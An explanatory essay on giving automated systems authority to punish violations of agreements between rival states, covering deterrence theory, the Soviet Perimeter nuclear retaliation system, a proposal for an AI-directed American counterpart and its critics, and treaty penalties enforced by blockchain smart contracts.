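# Giving automated systems the authority to punish violations of agreements between rival powers

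## Why agreements between rivals are hard to enforce

Under delegated punishment authority, an automated system imposes a sanction or retaliates once set conditions are met, without a new human decision. The trigger consists of those conditions and the evidence that they have been met. Proposals include automatic nuclear retaliation, treaty fines that a computer program collects, and processors that would stop running when their owner breaks an agreed limit on AI development. Opponents want people to decide every punishment. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether automation makes a threat more believable, whether a machine can tell a real violation from a false alarm, and whether anyone could stop an automatic response before it escalated.

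The proposals exist because no higher authority can enforce agreements between rival states. If a supplier breaks a contract, the customer can sue, and bailiffs and police can enforce the court's ruling. A state can complain when a rival breaks a treaty, but it has no equivalent means of enforcement to call on. Scholars have long disagreed about how much this matters. *Coercive Enforcement of International Law* (2012), a survey chapter, contrasts sceptics, who think law without a central enforcer merely reflects the interests and power of states, with scholars such as Louis Henkin, who saw a "culture of compliance" among states. Even Henkin gave retaliation and sanctions by other states a crucial role.

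A few treaties have enforcement clauses. The political scientists Tora Skodvin and Jon Hovi listed five, among them the Chemical Weapons Convention and the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, Bromund (2018) doubts that all five count as enforcement. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can recommend collective measures or refer a grave case to the UN Security Council. The WTO's arbitrators rule on trade disputes, but if the losing country ignores a ruling, any retaliation has to come from the winning country. Bromund likens these bodies to judges who rely on states to do the police work.

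Rivals have no outside enforcer, so an agreement between them lasts only if keeping it serves each party's own interest. A party may keep it because it fears reprisal or because it hopes for further deals. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future agreements worth more than the momentary gain. Where no future dealings are expected, he proposed creating them by dividing one exchange into a series of smaller ones. Suppose two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Each will be tempted to let the other go first and then keep its money. If they alternate small instalments instead, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

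Outside coercion may even undermine enforcement. Studies of private contracts give some evidence that coercive sanctions crowd out self-enforcement. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan (2004) argued that the same can happen with treaties, and that some treaties are best designed with limited coercion or none. Their argument relies on an analogy between people and states, but it is still a reason not to assume that adding a penalty clause to a working agreement is harmless.

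Carrying out an agreement in instalments does little to prevent cheating when a single violation, such as building a secret arsenal, could give one side such a large advantage that it no longer cares about the next deal. In such cases, states rely on threats instead.

### Why the threat lapses

Around 1960, the debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect cheating. Iklé (1960) objected in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, that the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to gain even if it is caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts how Iklé developed the point a year later. If the injured state only restores the military balance that would have existed without the treaty, the cheat ends up no worse off than before, and it gains if nobody notices. To deter cheating, the injured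 state has to go further, which means heavier defence spending and a sharper arms race for itself as well.

Punishing a violation hurts the state that does the punishing. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls the result the sanctioners' dilemma. Everyone who benefits from a rule gains when a violator is punished, but only the punisher bears the burden, so each state would rather leave it to another. In his model, a state first decides whether to violate a rule. A powerful state with a stake in the rule then decides whether to impose sanctions, and the rest of the world, which cannot always tell enforcement from bullying, decides whether to support or oppose the sanctioner. The powerful state will impose sanctions only if the violation hurts it more than sanctioning would, including the political damage from any opposition it expects. The would-be violator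 can anticipate this, and complies only if it expects sanctions and expects them to hurt more than compliance.

Roberts found that, in the two big weapons cases of the 1990s, states were reluctant to act against distant violators that posed little danger to them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's.

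Thompson thinks states can sometimes enforce agreements despite the dilemma he describes. A dominant state may gain enough from a rule to enforce it alone, and punishing one violator may discourage the next. Punishing violators can also earn a government a reputation for both toughness and upholding the law. International organisations make punishment politically easier by clarifying what the rule means and whether anyone broke it. Thompson also cautions that the sanctions we can observe come mostly from hard cases in which the threat had already failed, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Human enforcement can therefore succeed, but a rival can reasonably gamble that it will escape punishment.

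### Chicken and the use of tied hands

Schelling had described the same weakness from the threatener's side. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both parties has no reason to carry it out either before or after the other side moves. Once the threat has failed, acting on it serves no purpose, and both sides would rather forget it. A rival who foresees this can ignore the threat. The threatener lacks a credible commitment, meaning a promise or threat that others believe its maker will carry out even when doing so would hurt the maker at the time.

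The usual illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other; whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), recast the game as a territorial dispute between two countries, each of which chooses whether to mobilise its army. The academy used algebra. Here is one set of numbers that fits, with Country A's payoff first:

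| | B refrains | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A mobilises** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A warns that it will mobilise if B does. If B mobilises anyway, A gets a payoff of 1 by backing down and 0 by mobilising, so it backs down. B can foresee this, so it ignores the warning, mobilises and gets 4. Now suppose A commits in advance, where B can see it, to mobilising automatically if B does. B now gets 0 if it mobilises and 3 if it doesn't, so it stays at home, and A is better off than if it had kept the option of backing down.

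Schelling collected examples of people committing themselves by giving up control, such as a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver has to yield. Some trucks carried a sign that read "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control," which is the closest of his examples to delegating the authority to punish. A robber who reads the sign gains nothing by threatening the driver. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. An automatic system for punishing violations would be an attempt to build one.

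The truck's lock does little harm if it stays shut by mistake, but in a game of chicken, two sides that bind themselves to incompatible positions collide. A commitment that the rival does not know about cannot deter it, yet still takes effect. The academy also stressed Schelling's warning that investments in deterrence become dangerous when there are false alarms or when one side misreads the other's intentions.

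A has another reason not to make retaliation certain. In the table, slightly more than a one-in-four chance that A will mobilise in response is enough to deter B. At exactly one in four, B expects three-quarters of 4 from mobilising, which is the 3 it would get by refraining. If A suspects that B might mobilise whatever the threat, a higher chance of retaliation adds to the risk of war without adding to deterrence.

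### The five steps of a punishment

Punishing a violation takes five steps: detecting the event, attributing it to whoever is responsible, deciding whether to punish, carrying out the punishment, and stopping it when the violation ends or the report proves wrong. Each step can be automated separately.

Automation here means a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to carry out, as defined in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard. This does not require intelligence, so even a tripwire counts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that designers can automate into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and offered a framework for choosing how far to automate each. Detecting a violation, attributing it, deciding on a punishment and carrying it out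 fit this scheme closely. Stopping a punishment has to be considered separately, because a system can reverse some punishments, such as freezing a bank account, but not others, such as firing a missile.

The steps of enforcement can be automated separately. A speed camera detects a speeding car and software reads the number plate, but an officer may still decide whether to issue the fine. Alternatively, human inspectors can report a violation and a program can then transfer the money without anyone's approval. Schelling's essay describes a paper version, in which police officers carried numbered tickets that nobody could erase. If an officer wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver's threats could no longer change the decision.

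Whether a government has delegated the authority to punish depends on how the decision to punish is made. A government could automate every sensor it owns and still have delegated nothing if a person must approve each punishment. Under a different rule, a person can only veto, and the punishment goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Or the system may involve no person at all once it is running. The same official may sit at the same screen under the approval and veto rules, but if that official hesitates, sleeps through the alarm, quarrels with colleagues or dies, the punishment is blocked under the first rule and goes ahead under the second. Snapback uses this difference by returning suspended sanctions unless a vote passes to keep them suspended.

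An override is a person's power to stop or reverse an automatic action, and a veto is one form of it. An override protects against mistakes, but it also weakens the commitment to punish. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat, because any loophole the rival can see makes the threat weaker. An official who can cancel the punishment is such a loophole, because the rival can plead with or frighten that official.

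Designers must also decide what the system does when it breaks. A fail-safe system stops acting when something goes wrong, while a fail-deadly system strikes. A rival can disarm a fail-safe system by blinding its sensors or cutting its cables. The appeal of a fail-deadly system is that the same sabotage would set it off, but a storm that brings down the cables might also set it off. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack destroyed its leadership.

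### A test for whether the threat works

Consider a state that is thinking about cheating. Let *G* be its gain from cheating and *S* the cost to it of being punished. Let *p* be the chance that monitors report a violation if it cheats, *f* the chance that they wrongly report one if it complies, and *q* the chance that a report leads to punishment. By cheating, the state expects *G* − *p* × *q* × *S*. By complying it expects −*f* × *q* × *S*, because it may suffer a punishment it has not earned. Compliance is the better choice when

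(*p* − *f*) × *q* × *S* > *G*.

Economists use nearly the same calculation for ordinary crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in the 18th century and credit Gary Becker's 1968 article with reviving the subject. They also explain, attributing the point to Png (1986), that errors in both directions weaken deterrence, because acquitting the guilty lowers the expected punishment for crime and convicting the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying the law. In the standard theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe it, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. In the inequality, too, adding 0.1 to *f* weakens deterrence exactly as much as subtracting 0.1 from *p*.

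Suppose a rival gains 10 by violating an agreement and loses 40 if punished, and monitors catch half of all violations. The left-hand side of the inequality is the loss a violator can expect from punishment.

| *p* | *f* | *q* | Worth of the threat | Expected result of cheating | Expected result of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 | +2 | 0 | Cheat |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 20 | −10 | 0 | Comply |
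| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 8 | −10 | −12 | Cheat |

The top row could describe a reluctant alliance that punishes four reports in ten. Its threat is worth 8, less than the gain of 10 from a violation, so it fails to deter. If a machine punishes every report, the threat is worth 20 and deters, though any *q* above 0.5 would have been enough. In the bottom row the machine still punishes every report, but monitors also accuse a complying state three times in ten. This reduces the threat to 8, and no value of *q* can make it large enough to deter.

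The false-alarm probability *f* can reach 0.3 even with a modern sensor, because it has to cover the whole period over which the state weighs its choice. If a monitor checks once a day and each check has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 31 percent.

Honest states also do badly in the bottom row. A state that complies loses 12 on average, compared with 4.8 under the reluctant alliance, which has the same false alarms. It has lost assurance, the target's confidence that it will escape punishment if it complies. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities at all. A state facing those odds might likewise decline to sign an agreement.

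Harsher penalties are not an easy solution when false alarms are possible. Schelling held that a threat's size weakens deterrence only if it makes the threat hard to believe, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. But false alarms mean that some punishments fall on states that complied. A heavier punishment also often does more harm to the punisher, so *q* tends to fall as *S* rises when humans decide whether to punish. Automation is attractive partly because it might prevent that fall. Penalties can be too mild as well. Iklé's complaint about merely restoring the balance follows from the same arithmetic, because if punishment only takes back the gain, *S* equals *G*, and no combination of chances can make the left-hand side larger than the right.

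The inequality leaves out a good deal, most obviously that the punished state may retaliate, but it does show that automating punishment helps by raising *q*. Automating punishment does not by itself improve *p* or *f*, which depend on verification, the means by which parties check whether the others are complying. Better sensors and analysis may improve both, but a government can buy those and still leave the punishment to people. Even the gain in *q* is not guaranteed, because deterrence depends on the rival's estimate of *q*, and a rival who suspects a hidden off switch will put it well below 1.

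## The case for automatic nuclear retaliation

Schelling's argument for binding oneself in advance has its most extreme application in nuclear war. A country that has just lost its cities cannot get them back by destroying someone else's, so an attacker may gamble that the survivors will see no point in retaliating. An attacker may also attempt a decapitation strike, which aims to kill everyone with the power to order retaliation and destroy their communications. Such a strike is attractive because a few missiles might prevent the use of an arsenal of thousands.

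Retaliation that no surviving leader needs to order would remove that attraction. Suppose an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off with probability *d*. Let *r* be the chance that leaders who survive order retaliation, and *a* the chance that retaliation happens when no leader can order it. The overall chance of punishment, the *q* of the earlier inequality, is then

*q* = (1 − *d*) × *r* + *d* × *a*.

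If a first strike has a probability *d* = 0.8 of killing the leaders, and surviving leaders would retaliate with probability *r* = 0.9, the overall probability of retaliation, *q*, is only 0.18 without a backup. A backup that works nine times in ten raises *q* to 0.9 whatever the value of *d*, so the attacker gains nothing by killing the leaders. If the backup is more likely to retaliate than the leaders are, the attacker has a reason to keep them alive.

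The same arrangement might make an accidental war less likely. When radar reports incoming missiles, leaders who doubt that they could retaliate later have a reason to launch at once, although the report may be wrong. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed that they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact, as the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) reported in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Let *c* be the leaders' confidence that a warning is real, *s* the chance that their side could still retaliate if they waited, *V* the value they place on retaliating against a real attack, and *M* the harm of starting a war by mistake. Launching at once looks better to them when

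*c* × (1 − *s*) × *V* > (1 − *c*) × *M*.

Say *M* is ten times *V*. If waiting leaves leaders a 20 percent chance of being able to retaliate, they will launch once they are about 93 percent sure of the warning. If waiting leaves a 90 percent chance, they have to be more than 99 percent sure. These numbers are invented, but for any values, the more certain leaders are that they can retaliate later, the longer they can wait for better evidence.

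Neither argument strictly requires a machine, since people can also retaliate on behalf of dead leaders. The United States relied mostly on people, while the Soviet Union gave machines a larger role. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. For three decades the US air force also kept a command aircraft in the sky at all times, with a crew who could give the launch order. The air force had rockets that could broadcast launch orders too, but a person still had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*.

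### How Perimeter worked

In the late 1960s, a Soviet government commission recommended that the country plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes the command system that followed. In peacetime, the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If early-warning sensors raised an alarm, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff, the top military command, would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could choose not to respond, for instance if a single missile looked like an accident. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

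This procedure had a gap, because the leaders might die after sending the preliminary command and before ordering a launch. Perimeter was the backup for that case. Nicholas Thompson, whose main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped to build the system, described it as a series of conditions:

1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is semi-dormant.
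2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a communication link to the General Staff's war room. If it does, and a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, it shuts down, because someone who can order a counterattack is probably alive.
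4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If that person decides to launch, command missiles take off from hardened silos and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles that are left.

A storm that cut the cables would therefore not have been enough to set off a launch, because someone also had to have switched the system on and the sensors had to have registered a nuclear explosion. In 1992 an interviewer asked Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, whether an earthquake could trigger the system. He replied that it was switched off except in a crisis, according to the interview notes in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. His answer covers only peacetime. Blair thought that nobody could know the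 risk of an accidental launch but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when the system would be on.

Blair also reconstructed a test of the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who confirmed key details. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. The General Staff had sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message, which contained part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles, enabled the station to act on its own. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The command missile relayed the order in flight to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. By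 Blair's account, the exercise tested the relay of orders but not whether the sensors could recognise a nuclear attack.

### The dispute over the crew

Blair and Yarynich both described people in the bunker, but their accounts differ over whether those people could refuse to launch. Blair said the system needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and was otherwise totally automated. Yarynich insisted that the team had a real choice, telling Nicholas Thompson, "I would like to underline *can* launch."

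Soviet insiders also contradicted one another. In December 1992, Korobushin told John Hines, an American interviewer, that the system would launch every remaining missile automatically, without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. Surikov's superiors had approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Hines and colleagues record that Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. According to Surikov, the trigger was never built.

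Surikov's version has more support. Yarynich said that Soviet engineers designed several systems before 1985 that could launch a counterattack with no human involvement, and that the high command rejected all of them. The journalist David Hoffman gives a similar account in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009). Podvig found in Soviet documents that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a "threatening period" while notifying the adversary. The idea had too little support among the leadership, and the command system never operated in that mode.

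Some of the disagreement may be about names. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command missiles and "Dead Hand" for the arrangement in which a reserve command post would issue the launch order automatically. One witness could truthfully say that the Soviet Union built Perimeter but never Dead Hand, while another used both names for the whole system. Podvig adds that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have had.

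If Yarynich was right, the sensors determined who held the authority to retaliate, and a person decided whether to use it. In that case, Perimeter did not fully delegate the authority to punish, because a launch required a new human decision. It is hard to say how much of a safeguard that decision was. Nicholas Thompson pointed out that the officer would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground, with every sign that an enemy had just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich said he didn't know whether he would push the button.

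Little information is available about Perimeter today. Leonid Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) cites a 2011 newspaper interview in which General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, confirmed that the system existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin says that its capabilities are unknown and that a report that Perimeter relies on AI software is unconfirmed.

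Russia's Dead Hand system returned to the news in September 2026. In *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch used procurement records to describe secret construction at a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig disputed the headline in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), writing that Russia could not have reactivated a system it had never deactivated. He accepted that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade of the site, but saw nothing to suggest that the principles of nuclear command had changed. The records are good evidence of construction, but much weaker evidence about who, or what, would give the order to launch.

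### A deterrent that nobody announced

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not announced it when an American general sends his bombers to attack. The title character points out that a secret machine deters nobody. The real Soviet Union made the same apparent mistake by keeping its own system, Perimeter, secret for years. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Nicholas Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time.

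In a radio interview carried by the American public broadcaster KPBS (2009), Thompson gave three explanations for why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret from the Americans. First, the Soviet military was extremely secretive. Second, it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick a system they knew about. Third, the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. An official who believed that retaliation was certain would feel less need to launch because of a radar signal that might be a flock of geese. He could switch on Perimeter and wait, since nuclear explosions at home are far easier to confirm than missile launches thousands of miles away. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists."

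This is the argument about waiting from the start of the section, and it would explain the secrecy, because only Soviet leaders had to know about the system for it to work. The evidence is mostly what former insiders said some 25 years later, and others remembered things differently. Korobushin told Hines that the main aim had been a control system that could launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and he asked why else the country would have spent billions of rubles on such speed. Surikov went further, saying that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond effectively.

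Podvig disagrees with both. In his account, the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before retaliating. Launching on warning was technically possible but extremely risky, because Soviet radars could not see missiles early enough and satellites added little time for a decision. His account fits the design of the command system better, but Surikov's testimony still shows that the argument depends on leaders trusting the backup. If they suspect that it will fail, they are under the same pressure to launch early as if it did not exist.

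A system meant to restrain Soviet leaders could also have deterred American ones. The officials who proposed notifying the adversary in a threatening period evidently saw value in publicity, and Yarynich later argued that Russia should talk openly about the system to deter future enemies. Publicity would have risked sabotage. A government that wants to deter a rival with an automatic system has to reveal enough for the rival to believe in it, but that information may also help the rival defeat the system.

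### A proposal for an American system

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because a president could have too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, according to a RAND engineer they quote. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any warning. Before impact, a president would have to learn of the attack, choose a response and send the order over communications that might already be damaged.

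They considered three options that left the decision with people. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, and accept the deaths that waiting would involve. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. Or it could station fast missiles near its rivals, so that they were equally short of time and had a reason to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance on the response to each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct it.

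Lowther and McGiffin stressed that their proposed system would go well beyond Perimeter, since it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. That difference weakens their case. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the General Staff. A system built to respond within a six-minute missile flight would have to act on a warning, and warnings can be false, as in September 1983, when Soviet satellites mistakenly detected American missiles. Such a system would still reduce the attacker's hope of striking before anyone could respond, but it would give up the benefit Perimeter's defenders valued most, which was time to find out whether the attack was real.

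The proposal was tentative. It acknowledged that AI had many failures, that a system could not learn from repeated rounds of nuclear war, and that every option carried serious risk. Its main stated concern was that existing plans ignored the shortage of time. In the press, Matt Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) summarised the solution more bluntly as giving AI control over the launch button.

*Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien's 2019 reply in the same magazine, disputed their claim that warning time had shrunk. Russia's Avangard, a glide vehicle carried by a ballistic missile, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but that had been true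 for decades. O'Brien concluded that Russia had designed most of its new weapons to get past American missile defences, not to kill the president before he could act.

O'Brien also doubted that an automated system could trust its data, since an enemy has every reason to feed sensors false information before a war and destroy them once it begins. When Lowther and McGiffin cited a computer that excelled at the board game Go, he answered that a Go player always knows where the stones are. AI has advanced enormously since 2019, so some of his doubts about how it handles ambiguous data are out of date, but better software still cannot recover the data a destroyed radar would have collected.

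His alternatives were mobile command posts, redundant communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed orders for submarine captains to open if their government is gone. Several American ballistic missile submarines are always at sea, where a strike on Washington cannot reach them. The command posts, communications and aircraft lower *d* by helping leaders survive and stay in contact with their forces. The sealed orders raise *a* because captains could retaliate after the leaders' deaths. None of these measures requires a machine to decide whether to retaliate. They are the strongest reply to the proposal because they would work even if Lowther and McGiffin are right about warning time.

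### From nuclear retaliation to treaties

Perimeter was designed to retaliate for a nuclear attack, not to enforce an agreement, and no treaty was needed to define such an attack. Some of the reasoning behind it still applies to treaty enforcement.

A state that breaks a treaty can also try to prevent its punishment. It might veto a resolution, bribe an official or threaten a small ally whose vote the others need, though it is unlikely to kill the people who would punish it. The same formula applies if *d* is the chance that the violator blocks the decision in one of these ways. If the penalty takes effect without a decision, the violator gains nothing by blocking one.

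The argument about waiting also applies to punishing violations of agreements. Governments that are confident they can still impose a penalty in three months can send inspectors first, rather than act on an early report because they fear their coalition will fall apart. That confidence helps only if the violator cannot use the three months to put itself beyond punishment, for example by finishing a secret arsenal.

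Other features of Perimeter have no close equivalent in automated treaty enforcement. Sensors can detect the light, shock and radiation from a nuclear explosion within moments, but an undeclared laboratory produces no such distinctive signals, and whether it breaks a treaty may depend on how lawyers read a clause. Soviet officials could also leave Perimeter off until a crisis, whereas a state that cheats secretly gives officials no reason to switch an enforcement system on.

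The greatest difference between nuclear retaliation and treaty enforcement is why leaders do not act. Perimeter was for leaders who could not give an order because they were dead or cut off. After a treaty violation, the leaders of the injured states are alive and in contact with one another, but punishing the violator would usually harm them more than they are willing to accept. An automatic penalty would therefore overrule leaders who are able to punish the violator but prefer not to. Schelling's argument can justify this, because the same leaders might have wanted to bind themselves beforehand. By most accounts, the Soviet high command was unwilling to bind itself even for the case in which everyone in charge was dead. Governments may still accept automatic fines, because they can refund one imposed by mistake.

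## The case for treaty penalties paid by smart contract

A practical advantage of a fine over a missile or an embargo is that the parties can hand over the money before anyone breaks the agreement, so nobody has to extract it from the violator. Some writers would leave the collection to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds when its coded conditions are met. They call an agreement between states that works this way a smart treaty.

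A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each with its own copy and no bank in charge. New entries go in only when the network accepts them as valid. Each block of entries is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the links that follow. A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger, with its own account. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, compares it to a ticket machine, which takes in money, gives out tickets as designed, and can return only money that is already inside. A simple smart contract might hold a buyer's payment and release it to the seller once the goods reach an agreed place.

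In *Fully-automated liberalism*, the political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg (2020) argued that the same device could make promises between states credible. International organisations can set demanding conditions for joining, but they have little power to punish a member that later breaks the rules. He wrote that smart contracts allow for "guaranteed punishment". His main example was the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions. In his version, each country would also pay a deposit into a smart contract. A country that missed its target would lose the deposit, and the money would go to people who had planted trees.

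A deposit can also bind a government's successors. Reinsberg suggested that if Barack Obama had staked money on the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump's withdrawal would have sent it to the Green Climate Fund, which supports adaptation projects. No country would have to take the risk alone, because the contract could stay inactive until enough others had joined. Reinsberg argued that this would work only if states put up the money and the contract's terms were clear enough for a program to evaluate.

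Max Rangeley and Jim Mignano made a similar claim in *The Potential of Smart Treaties* (2024). According to Lehmann, they mostly discuss possible uses, such as non-aggression treaties, and expect "broad geopolitical consequences" from automatic enforcement.

### Two countries on the brink of war

Lehmann thought that the idea's supporters had skipped the question of how anyone would build a smart treaty, so he worked through a case. Nations A and B are close to war, and each fears that the other would gain by striking first. They agree that an aggressor will compensate its victim. Since no victim could collect the money in the middle of a war, both sides pay in beforehand. The treaty would then work like this:

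1. A and B each open an account on a blockchain.
2. Each buys cryptocurrency, the only money a blockchain can move, and deposits it in the contract.
3. If A attacks, someone or something reports the attack to the contract.
4. The contract transfers A's stake to B.
5. B sells the cryptocurrency for money it can spend.

The code can guarantee only the fourth step. The first depends on each government keeping its account's private key secret. A private key is a random number that works like a password, except that nobody can reset it, and whoever has it controls the account. If a thief copies B's key, the contract will pay B's compensation into an account that the thief can empty. An arbitrator who reports violations also needs a key. If the arbitrator loses it, no one can report an attack and the treaty is useless. A hacker who steals it can send the money to either country, and because the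 contract is public, the hacker can see how much money it holds.

Lehmann assumed that a useful treaty would need billions of dollars, and buying and selling that much of the currency is difficult. Earning 4 billion dollars in bitcoin by helping to run its network would take about three and a half years, even for a country that supplied a tenth of the network's computing power. Buying it is more realistic, since the carmaker Tesla once bought 1.5 billion dollars' worth in a single quarter. But B's compensation is worth little unless B can sell it, perhaps during a war.

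Governments would also have to be willing to use cryptocurrency. Lehmann lists reasons they might refuse, including cryptocurrency's association with crime, the energy that some blockchains consume, and the risk that wider use would weaken central banks' control over monetary policy. When El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender, it met criticism abroad and reluctance at home.

### Who reports the attack?

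A blockchain records payments but not troop movements, so a smart contract needs an oracle, a source that supplies data about events in the outside world. Neither A nor B can serve as the oracle, because each would profit from accusing the other.

A and B could appoint an arbitrator. Reinsberg describes an escrow that releases money when two of three parties sign. If A and B agree about what happened, they can settle it themselves, and if they disagree, the arbitrator's signature decides it. Lehmann objects that enforcement would then depend on a third party's judgment, so it would not be automatic. He is right, but other states still would not have to punish the violator, since the arbitrator only has to establish the facts and the penalty comes out of the violator's own deposit. This could bring *q*, the chance in the earlier inequality that a report leads to punishment, close to 1, as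 long as the violator cannot bribe or frighten the arbitrator.

Reinsberg hoped to do without an arbitrator in many cases, and proposed prediction markets as one substitute. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if A has invaded B. If it trades at 97 cents, traders think it very likely that A has invaded. Reinsberg argued that such prices are informative because traders risk their own money. He also pointed to Augur, a blockchain-based market that pays people to report outcomes, in proportion to the number of its tokens they own. These reporters have a reason to be honest, because a reputation for false reports would reduce the value of the tokens.

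Lehmann replies that an ordinary prediction market still needs someone trustworthy to say whether the invasion took place. A self-resolving market avoids this by treating the price itself as the truth. The smart treaty would pay the penalty once the price crossed a set limit, which would count as a violation. Lehmann calls such a market a bubble, because the contracts have no value apart from what other traders will pay for them, and he found very little evidence that their prices settle on the truth. These markets are also open to manipulation. If B stands to collect 12 billion dollars when the price crosses the limit, B can profitably spend several billion pushing it there.

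Reinsberg's other substitute was a network of connected sensors. Satellite images, for example, could show whether a country had preserved its rainforest. Lehmann accepts that this is technically possible and even assumes, for the sake of argument, that a sensor could detect the relevant facts with certainty. But he doubts that governments would put internet-connected devices in charge of billions of dollars, since a fault could trigger a transfer. Whoever runs the devices would also become the kind of trusted third party that the devices were supposed to replace. Reinsberg noted that someone could fool a solar sensor by shining an ultraviolet lamp on it. He saw promise in networks such as Chainlink, which combine several sources. This protects against one broken sensor or bribed operator, but less well against a staged event that all the sources record.

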